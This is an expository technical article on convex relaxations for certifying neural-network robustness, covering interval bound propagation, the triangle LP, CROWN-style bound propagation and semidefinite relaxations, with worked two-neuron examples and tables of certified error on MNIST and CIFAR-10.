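# Convex relaxations in AI safety: what their guarantees prove and what they leave out

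## What a robustness certificate claims and how a convex relaxation produces one

A convex relaxation replaces a hard optimization problem with an easier one. The hard problem is to find the smallest value of some quantity over a set whose shape prevents efficient search. The relaxation minimizes the same quantity over a larger set that is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This lets standard algorithms find the minimum without getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Because the larger set includes every original possibility, its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum, and such a bound can serve as a proof. In AI safety, researchers have used these bounds mostly to prove that a neural network behaves as intended on infinitely many inputs at once. The most developed case is the robustness of image classifiers.

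An image classifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a wrong class gets the highest score. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defenses that others then broke. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, recount that one defense lasted five days and that one team's attacks broke seven defenses from a single 2018 conference. A robustness certificate is an attempt to end this cycle. It is a proof that no change within a stated set, including changes nobody has thought of trying, alters the classifier's answer.

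### The verification problem

Take an input x whose correct class is y. The perturbation set B contains the changed inputs that the certificate covers. Most often it holds every input x′ whose coordinates each lie within some distance ε of the corresponding coordinates of x. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel at once by up to a tenth of the full range. For each wrong class j, the margin is the correct class's lead:

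margin_j(x′) = score_y(x′) − score_j(x′)

If every margin stays positive throughout B, the classifier is right on all of B. Verification is therefore a minimization, one for each wrong class:

m_j = the minimum of margin_j(x′) over all x′ in B

An attack gives an upper bound on the same minimum. The PGD attack (projected gradient descent) starts somewhere in B, takes repeated small steps that reduce the margin, and moves back to the nearest point of B whenever a step leaves it. If it finds a point with a negative margin, that point proves the network is vulnerable. If it doesn't, the search may have missed one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, report such a miss on a small network. They ran 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starting points on an image of an eight, with ε = 0.1, and the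 network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image in the same perturbation set that the network classified as a two.

### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

These networks alternate linear maps with the ReLU function, max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The full verification problem has a variable for every neuron and a constraint for every step of the computation. The perturbation set and the linear constraints are convex, but the ReLU constraints are not, because the graph of a ReLU is a bent line. For example, (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are on the graph, but their midpoint, (0, 0.5), is not.

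Fixing each neuron as on or off leaves only linear constraints, so the problem becomes a linear program (LP), which solvers handle well. But a neuron could be on or off if its input can take either sign within B. Such a neuron is called unstable, and k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k combinations.

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any method can avoid the enumeration for every network. Finding an input that violates the specification is an NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in all cases. Certifying that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete, and a short, quickly checkable proof may not even exist.

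Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, illustrates the reason with a construction. It starts from a logical formula with m clauses. Each clause has three parts, each a variable or its negation, and is true when at least one part is true. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses is NP-complete. Soltanalian builds four ReLUs per clause so that, at any input of 0s and 1s (false and true), a satisfied clause adds exactly 1/3 to the output and an unsatisfied one adds 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot raise the maximum, because rounding each coordinate to the nearer end never lowers the output. So the largest output over the whole box of inputs is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 if it is not. A verifier that could always determine whether the output stays below m/3 would therefore also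 solve the logic problem.

Verification remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it is coNP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, for any input set that contains an open region. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that finding a violation is NP-complete for deep networks with at most four neurons per layer. Soltanalian asked whether hard cases depend on delicate coincidences among the weights, which a little random noise would destroy. Not all of them do. Even with noise on every weight, no verifier that always gives the exact answer can run in expected polynomial time on every network, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently.

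These are worst-case theorems, and Soltanalian states explicitly that they do not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Exact verification was also slow in practice, at least early on. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could need several hours for one example on a network with 300 neurons.

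### What a relaxed bound can and cannot settle

A convex relaxation replaces each bent ReLU graph with a convex region around it. In the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), Zhao argues layer by layer that this is safe. Suppose the relaxed set contains every combination of values that the neurons up to some layer can take. A linear map preserves that containment, and the region around each ReLU contains the true graph, so the relaxed set at the next layer also contains every real combination. It also contains combinations that no input produces, but safety only requires that it include all the real ones.

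Let L be the smallest margin over the relaxed set, so that L ≤ m_j. If L is positive, the true minimum is also positive, and the calculation is a certificate against class j. If L is negative, we cannot tell from L alone whether a real input in B has a negative margin or the minimum is at one of the fictitious points.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. A verifier that reports "robust" only when L is positive is sound. It is generally not complete, so the absence of a certificate does not imply vulnerability, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) points out. The relaxation gap is the distance m_j − L between the true minimum and the bound. The verifier can prove that a margin is positive if the true margin is larger than this gap, but not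 if it is smaller.

### Two relaxations

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest relaxation in common use. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network and discards everything else. Suppose the values entering a linear layer with weights W and biases b lie in boxes with midpoints μ and half-widths r. After the layer,

new midpoint = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W|r

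where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. A ReLU then turns the bounds l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network. The cheapness comes from treating neurons as if they varied independently, although the same input drives them all.

The triangle relaxation keeps the link between each ReLU's input and its output. It goes back to Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. If a ReLU has input a between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output z satisfies

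z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality keeps the output on or below the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together the inequalities enclose a triangle with its third corner at the origin, and no smaller convex set contains the graph on that interval. When l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable and the relaxation is exact. All the error comes from unstable neurons, and it is greatest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows any value from 0 to −lu/(u − l).

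Interval arithmetic can supply the bounds l and u. Solving two further linear programs for each neuron gives tighter bounds, which make the triangle thinner. With the triangles as constraints, minimizing the margin is a linear program.

Solving that program to optimality is often unnecessary. Every linear program has a companion, its dual, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid bound on the original. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses this to avoid LP solvers. It sets most of the dual solution by a formula and computes the rest in a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. The resulting bound may be weaker than the LP's optimum, but it is still valid.

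### An example with two neurons

Raghunathan and colleagues use a network small enough to work through by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output counts as safe when 2.5 − (z₁ + z₂) is positive, so the task is to find how large z₁ + z₂ can get.

The true maximum of the sum is 2. If both neurons are on, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2, and if both are off, it is 0. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, so the network is safe.

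IBP bounds each neuron's input to [−2, 2], so each output lies in [0, 2] and the upper bound on the sum is 4. The sum could reach 4 only if x₂ were 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second at the same time. IBP has no constraint that excludes this.

For the triangle relaxation, put l = −2 and u = 2 into the upper line:

z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1

z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

Adding the two lines gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. This sum is a dual solution of the kind Wong and Kolter compute, and a reader can check it without trusting any solver. The linear program cannot prove a bound below 3, because the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, z₁ = z₂ = 1.5 satisfies all its constraints. The real network cannot produce that point, since on the input (1, 0) it has z₁ = z₂ = 1.

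Moving the safety threshold shows what each bound is good for.

| | Largest z₁ + z₂ | Smallest margin, threshold 1.5 | Smallest margin, threshold 2.5 | Smallest margin, threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Triangle relaxation | 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| IBP | 4 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

At 3.5, the triangle relaxation proves safety but IBP does not. At 2.5, the network is safe, but neither relaxation proves it. At 1.5, the network is unsafe, and both relaxed margins are negative, as they were at 2.5.

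The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so the remaining error of 1 comes from relaxing each ReLU separately. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, each triangle allows its neuron's output to be 0.5 too high, and the program allows both errors at once. Tighter methods must either constrain the neurons jointly, as a semidefinite relaxation does to get below 3, or split the problem into cases, as branch and bound does to reach 2.

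### From single certificates to certified error

A certificate covers one input and its perturbation set. To describe a whole classifier, researchers run the verifier on a test set and report the certified error, the share of inputs not certified as correctly and robustly classified. This includes inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack, inputs that an attack can flip, and robust inputs that the verifier failed to certify. The true robust error on the test set therefore lies between the error under a PGD attack and the certified error.

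The share of images counted as attackable depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes for each image, fell back on a linear program when time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. On MNIST at ε = 0.1 they report 2.23 percent, or 223 of the 10,000 test images, but some of those 223 may be robust.

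Wong and Kolter describe an MNIST classifier that "provably has less than 5.8% test error" under any attack with ε = 0.1. The proof covers only the perturbation sets around those particular test images, though it is easy to read the figure as a claim about new images too. They say that they do not address guarantees of generalization.

A further statistical step can supply one. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models*, a 2026 paper on randomly perturbed inputs, takes the step with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average. Suppose the test inputs are m independent draws from the same source as future inputs, and that s of them receive a certificate. Then, with probability at least 1 − ψ over the draw, the share of future inputs that the verifier could certify is at least

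s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m))

At 95 percent confidence with 10,000 test inputs, the subtracted term is about 1.4 percentage points, so a certified rate of 97.8 percent on the test set implies a rate of at least 96.4 percent in the population. With 100 test inputs, the term is nearly 14 points. The inference from test set to population fails if the developers chose the network by its results on those same inputs, or if future images come from a different source.

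Small samples are common because verification is slow, and some evidence suggests that they affect the results. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, stopping each at about 99.4 percent accuracy. They then ran a leading verifier on the first 100 test images. At ε = 0.007 it certified an average of 54 percent of the images, with a standard deviation across seeds of 29 percentage points, while accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a point. They also split the 100 inputs in half to see whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. They did on MNIST, but on a set of photographs of Martian frost the correlation fell as low as 0.31.

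That last figure is weak evidence because it comes from ten networks and fifty images a side. The networks were also trained without anything to promote certifiability, and the spread may well be smaller for networks trained to be certified. Still, the certified error measured on one network is a poor guide to the certified error of similar networks.

When a certified network is in use, nobody knows the correct label, so the verifier can prove only that the predicted class is the same throughout the perturbation set around the input received. If an attacker has already altered that input by at most ε, the original is also in this set, so the network would have given it the same answer, though that answer may be wrong.

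Zargarbashi and colleagues give up more than this in return for speed. They replace a slow certificate with a fast test, tuned on sample data so that, on average over future inputs, the rate at which it approves predictions flipped by an attack does not exceed a chosen limit. Because the guarantee covers only the average, any single approval may be wrong, and the rate may be higher for one class of inputs than for another.

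### Four ways a guarantee can fall short

A published guarantee can disappoint for different reasons. The bound may be loose, as it was for the two neurons at a threshold of 2.5, and then more computation may help. An assumption may be too narrow. Raghunathan and colleagues observe that many successful attacks make plainly visible but inconspicuous changes, or reword a text without altering its meaning. A proof about tiny shifts in pixel values does not cover these attacks. The proof or the arithmetic may contain a flaw. Le and Cao cite a benchmark of floating-point errors on which 3 percent of the verdicts from verification tools were incorrect. Finally, the theorem may concern a convex problem when practitioners solve a different, nonconvex one, in which case the guarantee is correct but does not apply to the method they use.

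## Linear relaxations: the 2019 test of how tight they can get

When the triangle relaxation gives a weak bound, the relaxation itself may be loose, or the shortcut used to compute the bound quickly may have lost precision. Telling these causes apart requires solving the relaxation to optimality and comparing the two bounds. Salman and colleagues did this in 2019, using more than 22 CPU-years, and concluded that the shortcuts caused only a small part of the weakness.

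### One linear program for the whole network

For a whole network, the linear program contains the triangles of every layer. Each triangle depends on the bounds l and u on its neuron's input, so the program is built layer by layer. In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each neuron's input, because the pixels vary independently. For the second layer, a solver minimizes and maximizes each neuron's input subject to the first layer's triangles. The resulting ranges define the second layer's triangles, which are added to the program to bound the third layer, and so on up to the margins.

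This is slow. For a network with 10,000 neurons, Salman and colleagues estimate that one image requires solving about 10,000 linear programs at roughly ten seconds each, or more than a day of computing. They needed a cluster of 1,000 machines.

### Passing lines backward

The fast methods simplify the triangle. They keep its upper line but replace the two lower sides, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, with a single line z ≥ αa, whose slope α lies between 0 and 1. Any such slope is valid, since αa is at most a when a is positive and at most 0 when a is negative. With one line above each ReLU and one below, no LP solver is necessary:

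1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result never exceeds the margin.
3. Write the neurons' inputs in terms of the previous layer's outputs, collect the coefficients, and repeat step 2.
4. At the input layer this leaves margin ≥ w·x′ + c for every x′ in the perturbation set. Around an image x, the smallest value of the right-hand side is w·x + c − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

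Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, prove that this backward substitution works for any activation function that can be bounded above and below by lines. Their method, CROWN, uses the same procedure to compute l and u for the hidden neurons, so the number of backward steps grows with the square of the depth. If the substitution stops after one layer each time, CROWN reduces to IBP.

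Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, under mild conditions, backward substitution gives the same bound as an LP solver using only those two lines per neuron. Its bound is therefore looser than the full linear program's because of the missing lower side and the wider ranges this causes in later layers.

The methods differ mainly in the slope. Wong and Kolter, who started from the dual problem, set α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Fast-Lin, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), is derived from the original problem and gives the same bounds. It runs at least a hundred times faster than LP-based methods. CROWN uses the slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU, which is 1 when u is larger than −l and 0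 when it is smaller. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN's certified bounds are up to 26 percent better than Fast-Lin's and take about a minute to compute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, gives the same bounds as CROWN and also accounts for rounding in the computation.

A variant of the two-neuron example shows how much the slope can matter. Let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] again, and look for the smallest value of z₁ − z₂, where

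z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.5), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true minimum is −1.5. Since z₂ has a negative coefficient, its upper line (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 takes its place, and α(x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) takes the place of z₁:

z₁ − z₂ ≥ (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂ + α/2 − 1

Over the box, the right-hand side is smallest at α/2 − 1 − |α − ½| − (α + ½).

| Slope α of the lower line for z₁ | Lower bound on z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
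| 0.5 (best possible) | −1.75 |
| 0.625 (Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin) | −1.94 |
| 1 (CROWN) | −2.5 |

The first neuron's input lies in [−1.5, 2.5], so CROWN's rule sets the slope to 1. This slope fits the ReLU most closely when the neuron is considered alone, but it gives the worst bound on the output, worse than the −2 from IBP.

Kern and colleagues point out that the lines that are best for each neuron need not be best for the output. Current verifiers therefore improve the slopes by gradient steps, a method known as α-CROWN. Every slope along the way is valid, so the search can stop at any time and still give a proof. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the method gives bounds competitive with those of the linear program and runs efficiently on graphics processors. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, say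 that this kind of bound propagation scales to networks with millions of neurons.

### The limit that all these methods share

Wong and Kolter's theorem shows that, for given ranges l and u, the best bound over all choices of the slopes α equals the optimum of the linear program. In the example, this optimum is −1.75, not −1.5.

Salman and colleagues prove that taking the dual of the original problem, with the true ReLUs still in it, gives no tighter a bound than relaxing the ReLUs first and then taking the dual. The dual replaces the network's equations with a penalty for violating them. The problem then splits into a separate task for each neuron, which is to minimize a linear function of a and z over the graph of that neuron's ReLU between l and u. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it, which here is the triangle. So the dual of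 the exact problem, the dual of the relaxed problem and the relaxed problem itself all have the same optimal value.

The theorem covers other activations, including sigmoid and tanh, as long as no two units in a nonlinear layer share an input. This result let Salman and colleagues place Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, IBP and Wong and Kolter's method in one framework, in which none can be tighter than what they call the optimal layer-wise relaxation.

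"Optimal" here refers to the best convex set around each nonlinear step taken separately. The smallest convex set around everything the network can do would give the exact minimum margin, by the same argument about linear functions, but nobody knows how to describe that set efficiently in general. The paper's title, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier*, is therefore broader than its theorem, because the framework leaves out semidefinite relaxations, relaxations that constrain several neurons jointly, verifiers based on Lipschitz constants, and anything that splits the problem into cases. These methods have drawbacks too. For example, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) applies joint constraints to only a small selection of neurons because generating them for every neuron takes too much computation. The excluded methods are also not always tighter, since the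 layer-wise program can give a tighter bound than the semidefinite one when each layer has one neuron.

### What the optimal linear program could certify

The theorem does not establish how far the ceiling is from the true value, so Salman and colleagues measured the gap. They compared the optimal linear program with the fast bound of Wong and Kolter, a PGD attack, and an exact mixed-integer search limited to one hour per problem. The search gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). The rows below are for networks with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 100 neurons, evaluated on the MNIST test set. They differ in whether they were trained on ordinary images, on images altered by PGD, or with the fast bound.

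| Training and ε | Error without attack | PGD error | Exact search | Certified error, optimal LP | Certified error, fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary, 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
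| Fast bound, 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Fast bound, 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1 misclassifies 15.86 percent of the test images, either outright or under the PGD attack, and the fast bound fails to certify 71.34 percent. Solving the relaxation to optimality lowers the uncertified share to 61.59 percent, which closes less than a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap could be real vulnerability that PGD missed. The exact search ran out of time on many images, so it only places the true robust error between 16.25 and 34.37 percent. Even if the true error is 34.37 percent, more than 27 percent of the test images are robust, yet the optimal linear program cannot certify them.

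Some rows are less informative. For the ordinary network at ε = 0.05, the exact search only narrows the true figure to between 53 and 94 percent, so the linear program's bound of 97.95 percent may be very loose or nearly right.

A second experiment compared the largest ε that each method could certify around an image with the smallest ε at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one for networks with ordinary or PGD training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the fast bound. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, the average certified radius was 0.015 with the fast bound and 0.019 with the optimal program, while PGD needed 0.053. Between 0.019 and 0.053, neither certification nor PGD could determine whether an adversarial example existed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the reported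 ratio was 1.5 to 2 for all networks.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the first because it used ten images per dataset and had no exact search. Part of each ratio may therefore come from PGD failing to find the nearest adversarial example.

### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness. One is that each triangle depends only on its own neuron's range. In the original two-neuron example, the neurons' inputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each range over [−2, 2]. Those ranges allow any combination in a square, but the combinations that can actually occur fill only a diamond with half the square's area. The triangles' upper lines have to hold on the whole square, so they allow the neurons' outputs to sum to 3, when the true maximum is 2.

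Chiu and colleagues make this diagnosis more precise by proving that α-CROWN loses nothing when it bounds a layer of ReLUs over a box of inputs. All the loss at that step therefore comes from putting the inputs in a box. The box fits especially badly when the attacker's limit is on the Euclidean length of the change. The possible inputs then form a ball or an ellipsoid, and in n dimensions the corners of the box around a ball are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface.

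Errors also compound, because a loose range in one layer widens the triangles there and loosens every later range. The radius experiment gives some evidence of how much this matters. Salman and colleagues also tried an intermediate method that takes the hidden neurons' ranges from the fast bound and solves only the final linear program exactly. On a PGD-trained MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, the average certified radius was 0.0208 with the fast bound, 0.0220 with the intermediate method and 0.0285 with the full program. Most of the improvement therefore came from tighter ranges inside the network. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the intermediate method and the full program both reached 0.0438, but the search moved in steps of about 5 percent, so it could have missed a small difference.

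The last source is the number of unstable neurons. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures a neuron's error by the area between its linear bounds and the ReLU. For the full triangle that area is −lu/2, so doubling both ends of the range quadruples it. A larger perturbation set both widens the ranges and makes more neurons unstable.

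### How the error grows with depth and radius

Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Relaxation*, try to quantify the growth. They report that the error increases exponentially with depth and linearly with the radius. Neither statement is quite a theorem. (Readers of the paper should also know that it swaps the usual terms and calls convex relaxations complete but unsound.)

The analysis replaces every ReLU with its upper line, z = q(a − l) with q = u/(u − l), where l and u come from IBP. This makes the whole network a single linear function. D is the largest difference, over all inputs in the box, between an output of this linear network and the same output of the original. The relaxation allows this linear network, so the relaxation's worst error at a fixed input is at least D.

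By the first theorem, D is at least the difference at the origin if the box contains the origin. The same holds for any point in the box, and the theorem does not involve depth. Depth enters in the discussion afterward, which expands the linear network's output at the origin into a sum of products of weight matrices, each scaled by its layer's q. The longest product has a factor for nearly every layer, and Papamichail and colleagues argue that it grows exponentially with depth if every entry of every scaled matrix has magnitude at least 1.

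Because q is at most 1, this condition requires every weight to have a magnitude of at least 1, and most weights in trained networks are far smaller. The condition is also insufficient, because positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, a two-by-two matrix whose rows are both (1, −1) satisfies it, but the square of that matrix is zero.

The second theorem bounds D by the largest upper bound that IBP gives for any output, provided the last layer also ends in a ReLU. This holds because a ReLU and its upper line both map the range from l to u onto the range from 0 to u. The paper also treats the IBP interval as the smallest one that contains the outputs of both networks. The bound on D does not depend on that claim, which is false beyond a single layer. In the original two-neuron example, IBP gives an upper bound of 4 on the sum, while the true maximum is 2 and the linear network's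 is 3.

The depth experiment used 30 random networks, one for each depth, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The average error did grow exponentially with depth. But with these weights no scaled entry can exceed 1 in magnitude, so the experiment does not meet the argument's condition. The growth more likely comes from each neuron summing over as many as 100 others, which also inflates the original network's outputs. As a share of the IBP output bound, the error rose only linearly. The setup is also odd because the paper computes the relaxation for a box of radius 0.025 around the origin but describes the test inputs as samples from the whole cube [−1, 1]¹⁰⁰. Almost all of those samples lie outside the box, where the upper lines need not be upper bounds.

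The evidence that the growth is linear in the radius is purely experimental. It comes from two small networks, one trained on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), tested on one image per class at radii from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Linear growth is expected at large radii, where the neurons' ranges widen in proportion to ε and the original image has little effect. It cannot hold in general at small radii, because the relaxation is exact until the first neuron becomes unstable. For MNIST, the values of ε that matter are mostly 0.3 or less, and the experiment includes only three nonzero radii in that range.

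Even an exact formula for D would not give the relaxation gap, because D measures how far the relaxation can deviate at some input, while the gap depends only on deviations that lower the minimum margin. For example, the triangle relaxation gives the correct minimum output for a single unstable ReLU, 0, even though its upper line is too high by as much as −lu/(u − l).

The figures of Salman and colleagues are more directly relevant to certification, though they cover few depths. On MNIST, with 100 neurons per layer, going from two hidden layers to nine raised the typical ratio of the PGD radius to the optimal certified radius from 1.8 to 2.3 under ordinary training and from 1.5 to 2.8 under PGD training. For networks trained on the fast bound, the ratio rose from about 1.3 to 1.4. In these results, the ratio grows with depth, but the training method affects it at least as much.

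### Choosing the network to suit the bound

Salman and colleagues themselves give the main reply to the 2019 result. When the aim is to build a robust classifier, it may not matter that a bound is loose on arbitrary networks, if training can find accurate networks on which it is tight. They cite IBP, which is looser still but gave the best certified results of its day when Gowal and colleagues trained networks with it.

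Their own table supports the reply. At ε = 0.1, the fast bound leaves 71.34 percent of images uncertified on the PGD-trained network and 18.32 percent on the network trained with that bound. The second network is more robust as well as easier to verify, since its exact error is 14.45 percent and the PGD-trained network's is at least 16.25 percent. Its error on unaltered images is slightly higher, at 4.09 percent against 3.33 percent. At ε = 0.3, the optimal program comes within a third of a percentage point of the exact error, but the network trained with the bound misclassifies 39 percent of images even without an attack.

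Training on the bound does not always make the relaxation tighter in relative terms. For the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the optimal certified radius fell short of PGD's by a median of 43 percent after training on the bound, compared with 25 percent after PGD training. But the certified radius was almost three times as large after training on the bound, at 0.078 compared with 0.028 after PGD training.

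None of this helps someone who has to verify a network that others have trained for accuracy alone. That person needs a method from outside the framework to get past the limit on tightness.

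## Semidefinite relaxations: tighter bounds and their price

Raghunathan and colleagues proposed such a method in 2018, a year before Salman and colleagues described the limit. Their relaxation is a semidefinite program (SDP), which optimizes over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues, and it constrains all the neurons of a network together. On some networks trained without regard to verification, it certifies most images, while a linear program certifies almost none. The SDP takes more computing time than the linear program, and faster solvers have only partly reduced it.

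### From the ReLU to a matrix

A ReLU with input a has the output z exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z(z − a) = 0

The equation restricts z to 0 or a, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The interval constraint l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as the quadratic inequality x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. These constraints only restate the problem, which is still nonconvex because of the products.

The next step is to give every product its own variable. For a network with one hidden layer, let v = (1, x₁, x₂, …, z₁, z₂, …) be the column vector containing the number 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs. Let P be the matrix vvᵀ, whose entries are the products of all pairs of entries of v. It contains z₁² and x₂z₁, and also z₁, as the product of 1 and z₁. Since each a is a linear function of the inputs, every constraint above is linear in the entries of P.

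The only nonconvex constraint left is that P has the form vvᵀ. This is equivalent to three simpler conditions: the corner entry is 1, P has no negative eigenvalues, and P has rank one. Only the rank condition is nonconvex, since the average of two different rank-one matrices generally has rank two. Raghunathan and colleagues drop the rank condition. Every real input still corresponds to a matrix that satisfies the remaining constraints, so the optimum of the resulting SDP is a valid bound.

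Each matrix that this allows is a table of averages over one or more scenarios, where a scenario assigns a number to every input and every neuron. A table built from a single scenario has rank one and describes a real run of the network. When there are several scenarios, the constraints have to hold only on average.

For deeper networks, P covers the neurons of every layer, and each hidden neuron gets a quadratic constraint that expresses its range.

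### The two-neuron example again

For z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, but the linear program's bound is 3.

A matrix without negative eigenvalues is also a table of dot products between vectors. The SDP therefore replaces each of the numbers 1, x₁, x₂, z₁ and z₂ with a vector. The vector that stands for 1, called e, has length 1, and the value of any other variable is its component along e. The input constraints become ‖x₁‖ ≤ 1 and ‖x₂‖ ≤ 1. The ReLU equation makes z perpendicular to z − a, which puts z on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to a. The farthest this sphere reaches in the direction of e is (a·e + ‖a‖)/2. Adding the two neurons gives

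(z₁ + z₂)·e ≤ x₁·e + (‖x₁ + x₂‖ + ‖x₁ − x₂‖)/2

The term x₁·e is at most 1. By the parallelogram law, the squares of the two lengths in parentheses sum to 2‖x₁‖² + 2‖x₂‖², which is at most 4, so the lengths sum to at most 2√2. The bound is therefore 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The SDP attains it when x₁ equals e and x₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to e.

With the safety threshold at 2.5, the SDP proves a margin of at least 0.09 and so certifies the network, which the linear program failed to do. The SDP is still not exact. At a threshold of 2.3, the network would be safe, but the SDP could not prove it.

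The matrix that attains 2.41 is an average of two equally weighted scenarios.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| z₁ | 1.71 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| z₂ | 0.71 | 1.71 | 1.21 |
| z₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

On the inputs of scenario A, the real network outputs 2 and 0, not 1.71 and 0.71. The ReLU equation fails in both scenarios, but the SDP constrains only the average, where the errors cancel.

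The SDP is not always tighter than the triangle relaxation. For a single ReLU with input a between l and u, the SDP allows outputs up to (a + √((l + u)a − lu))/2. This curve meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above the triangle's upper line in between, unless l = −u, when the two coincide. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* that a later method by Batten and colleagues adds the triangle's upper line to the SDP for this reason.

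### How much tighter the bounds are

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for random weights, the advantage grows with the number of neurons. They consider d inputs between −1 and 1 and m neurons, with every weight +1 or −1 at random, and bound the largest possible sum of the neurons' outputs. Each neuron's input ranges from −d to d. With all the inputs at 0, the triangle still allows each neuron an output of d/2, so the linear program's bound is at least md/2. The SDP's bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m and d are equal, the ratio of the two bounds grows in proportion to √d.

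The SDP's bound is also of the right order when there are at least as many neurons as inputs. If every input is 1 or −1, each neuron's input is a sum of d random signs, which is typically about √d in size, so the true maximum is at least of order m√d. However, the theorem is about untrained networks and does not carry over to trained ones.

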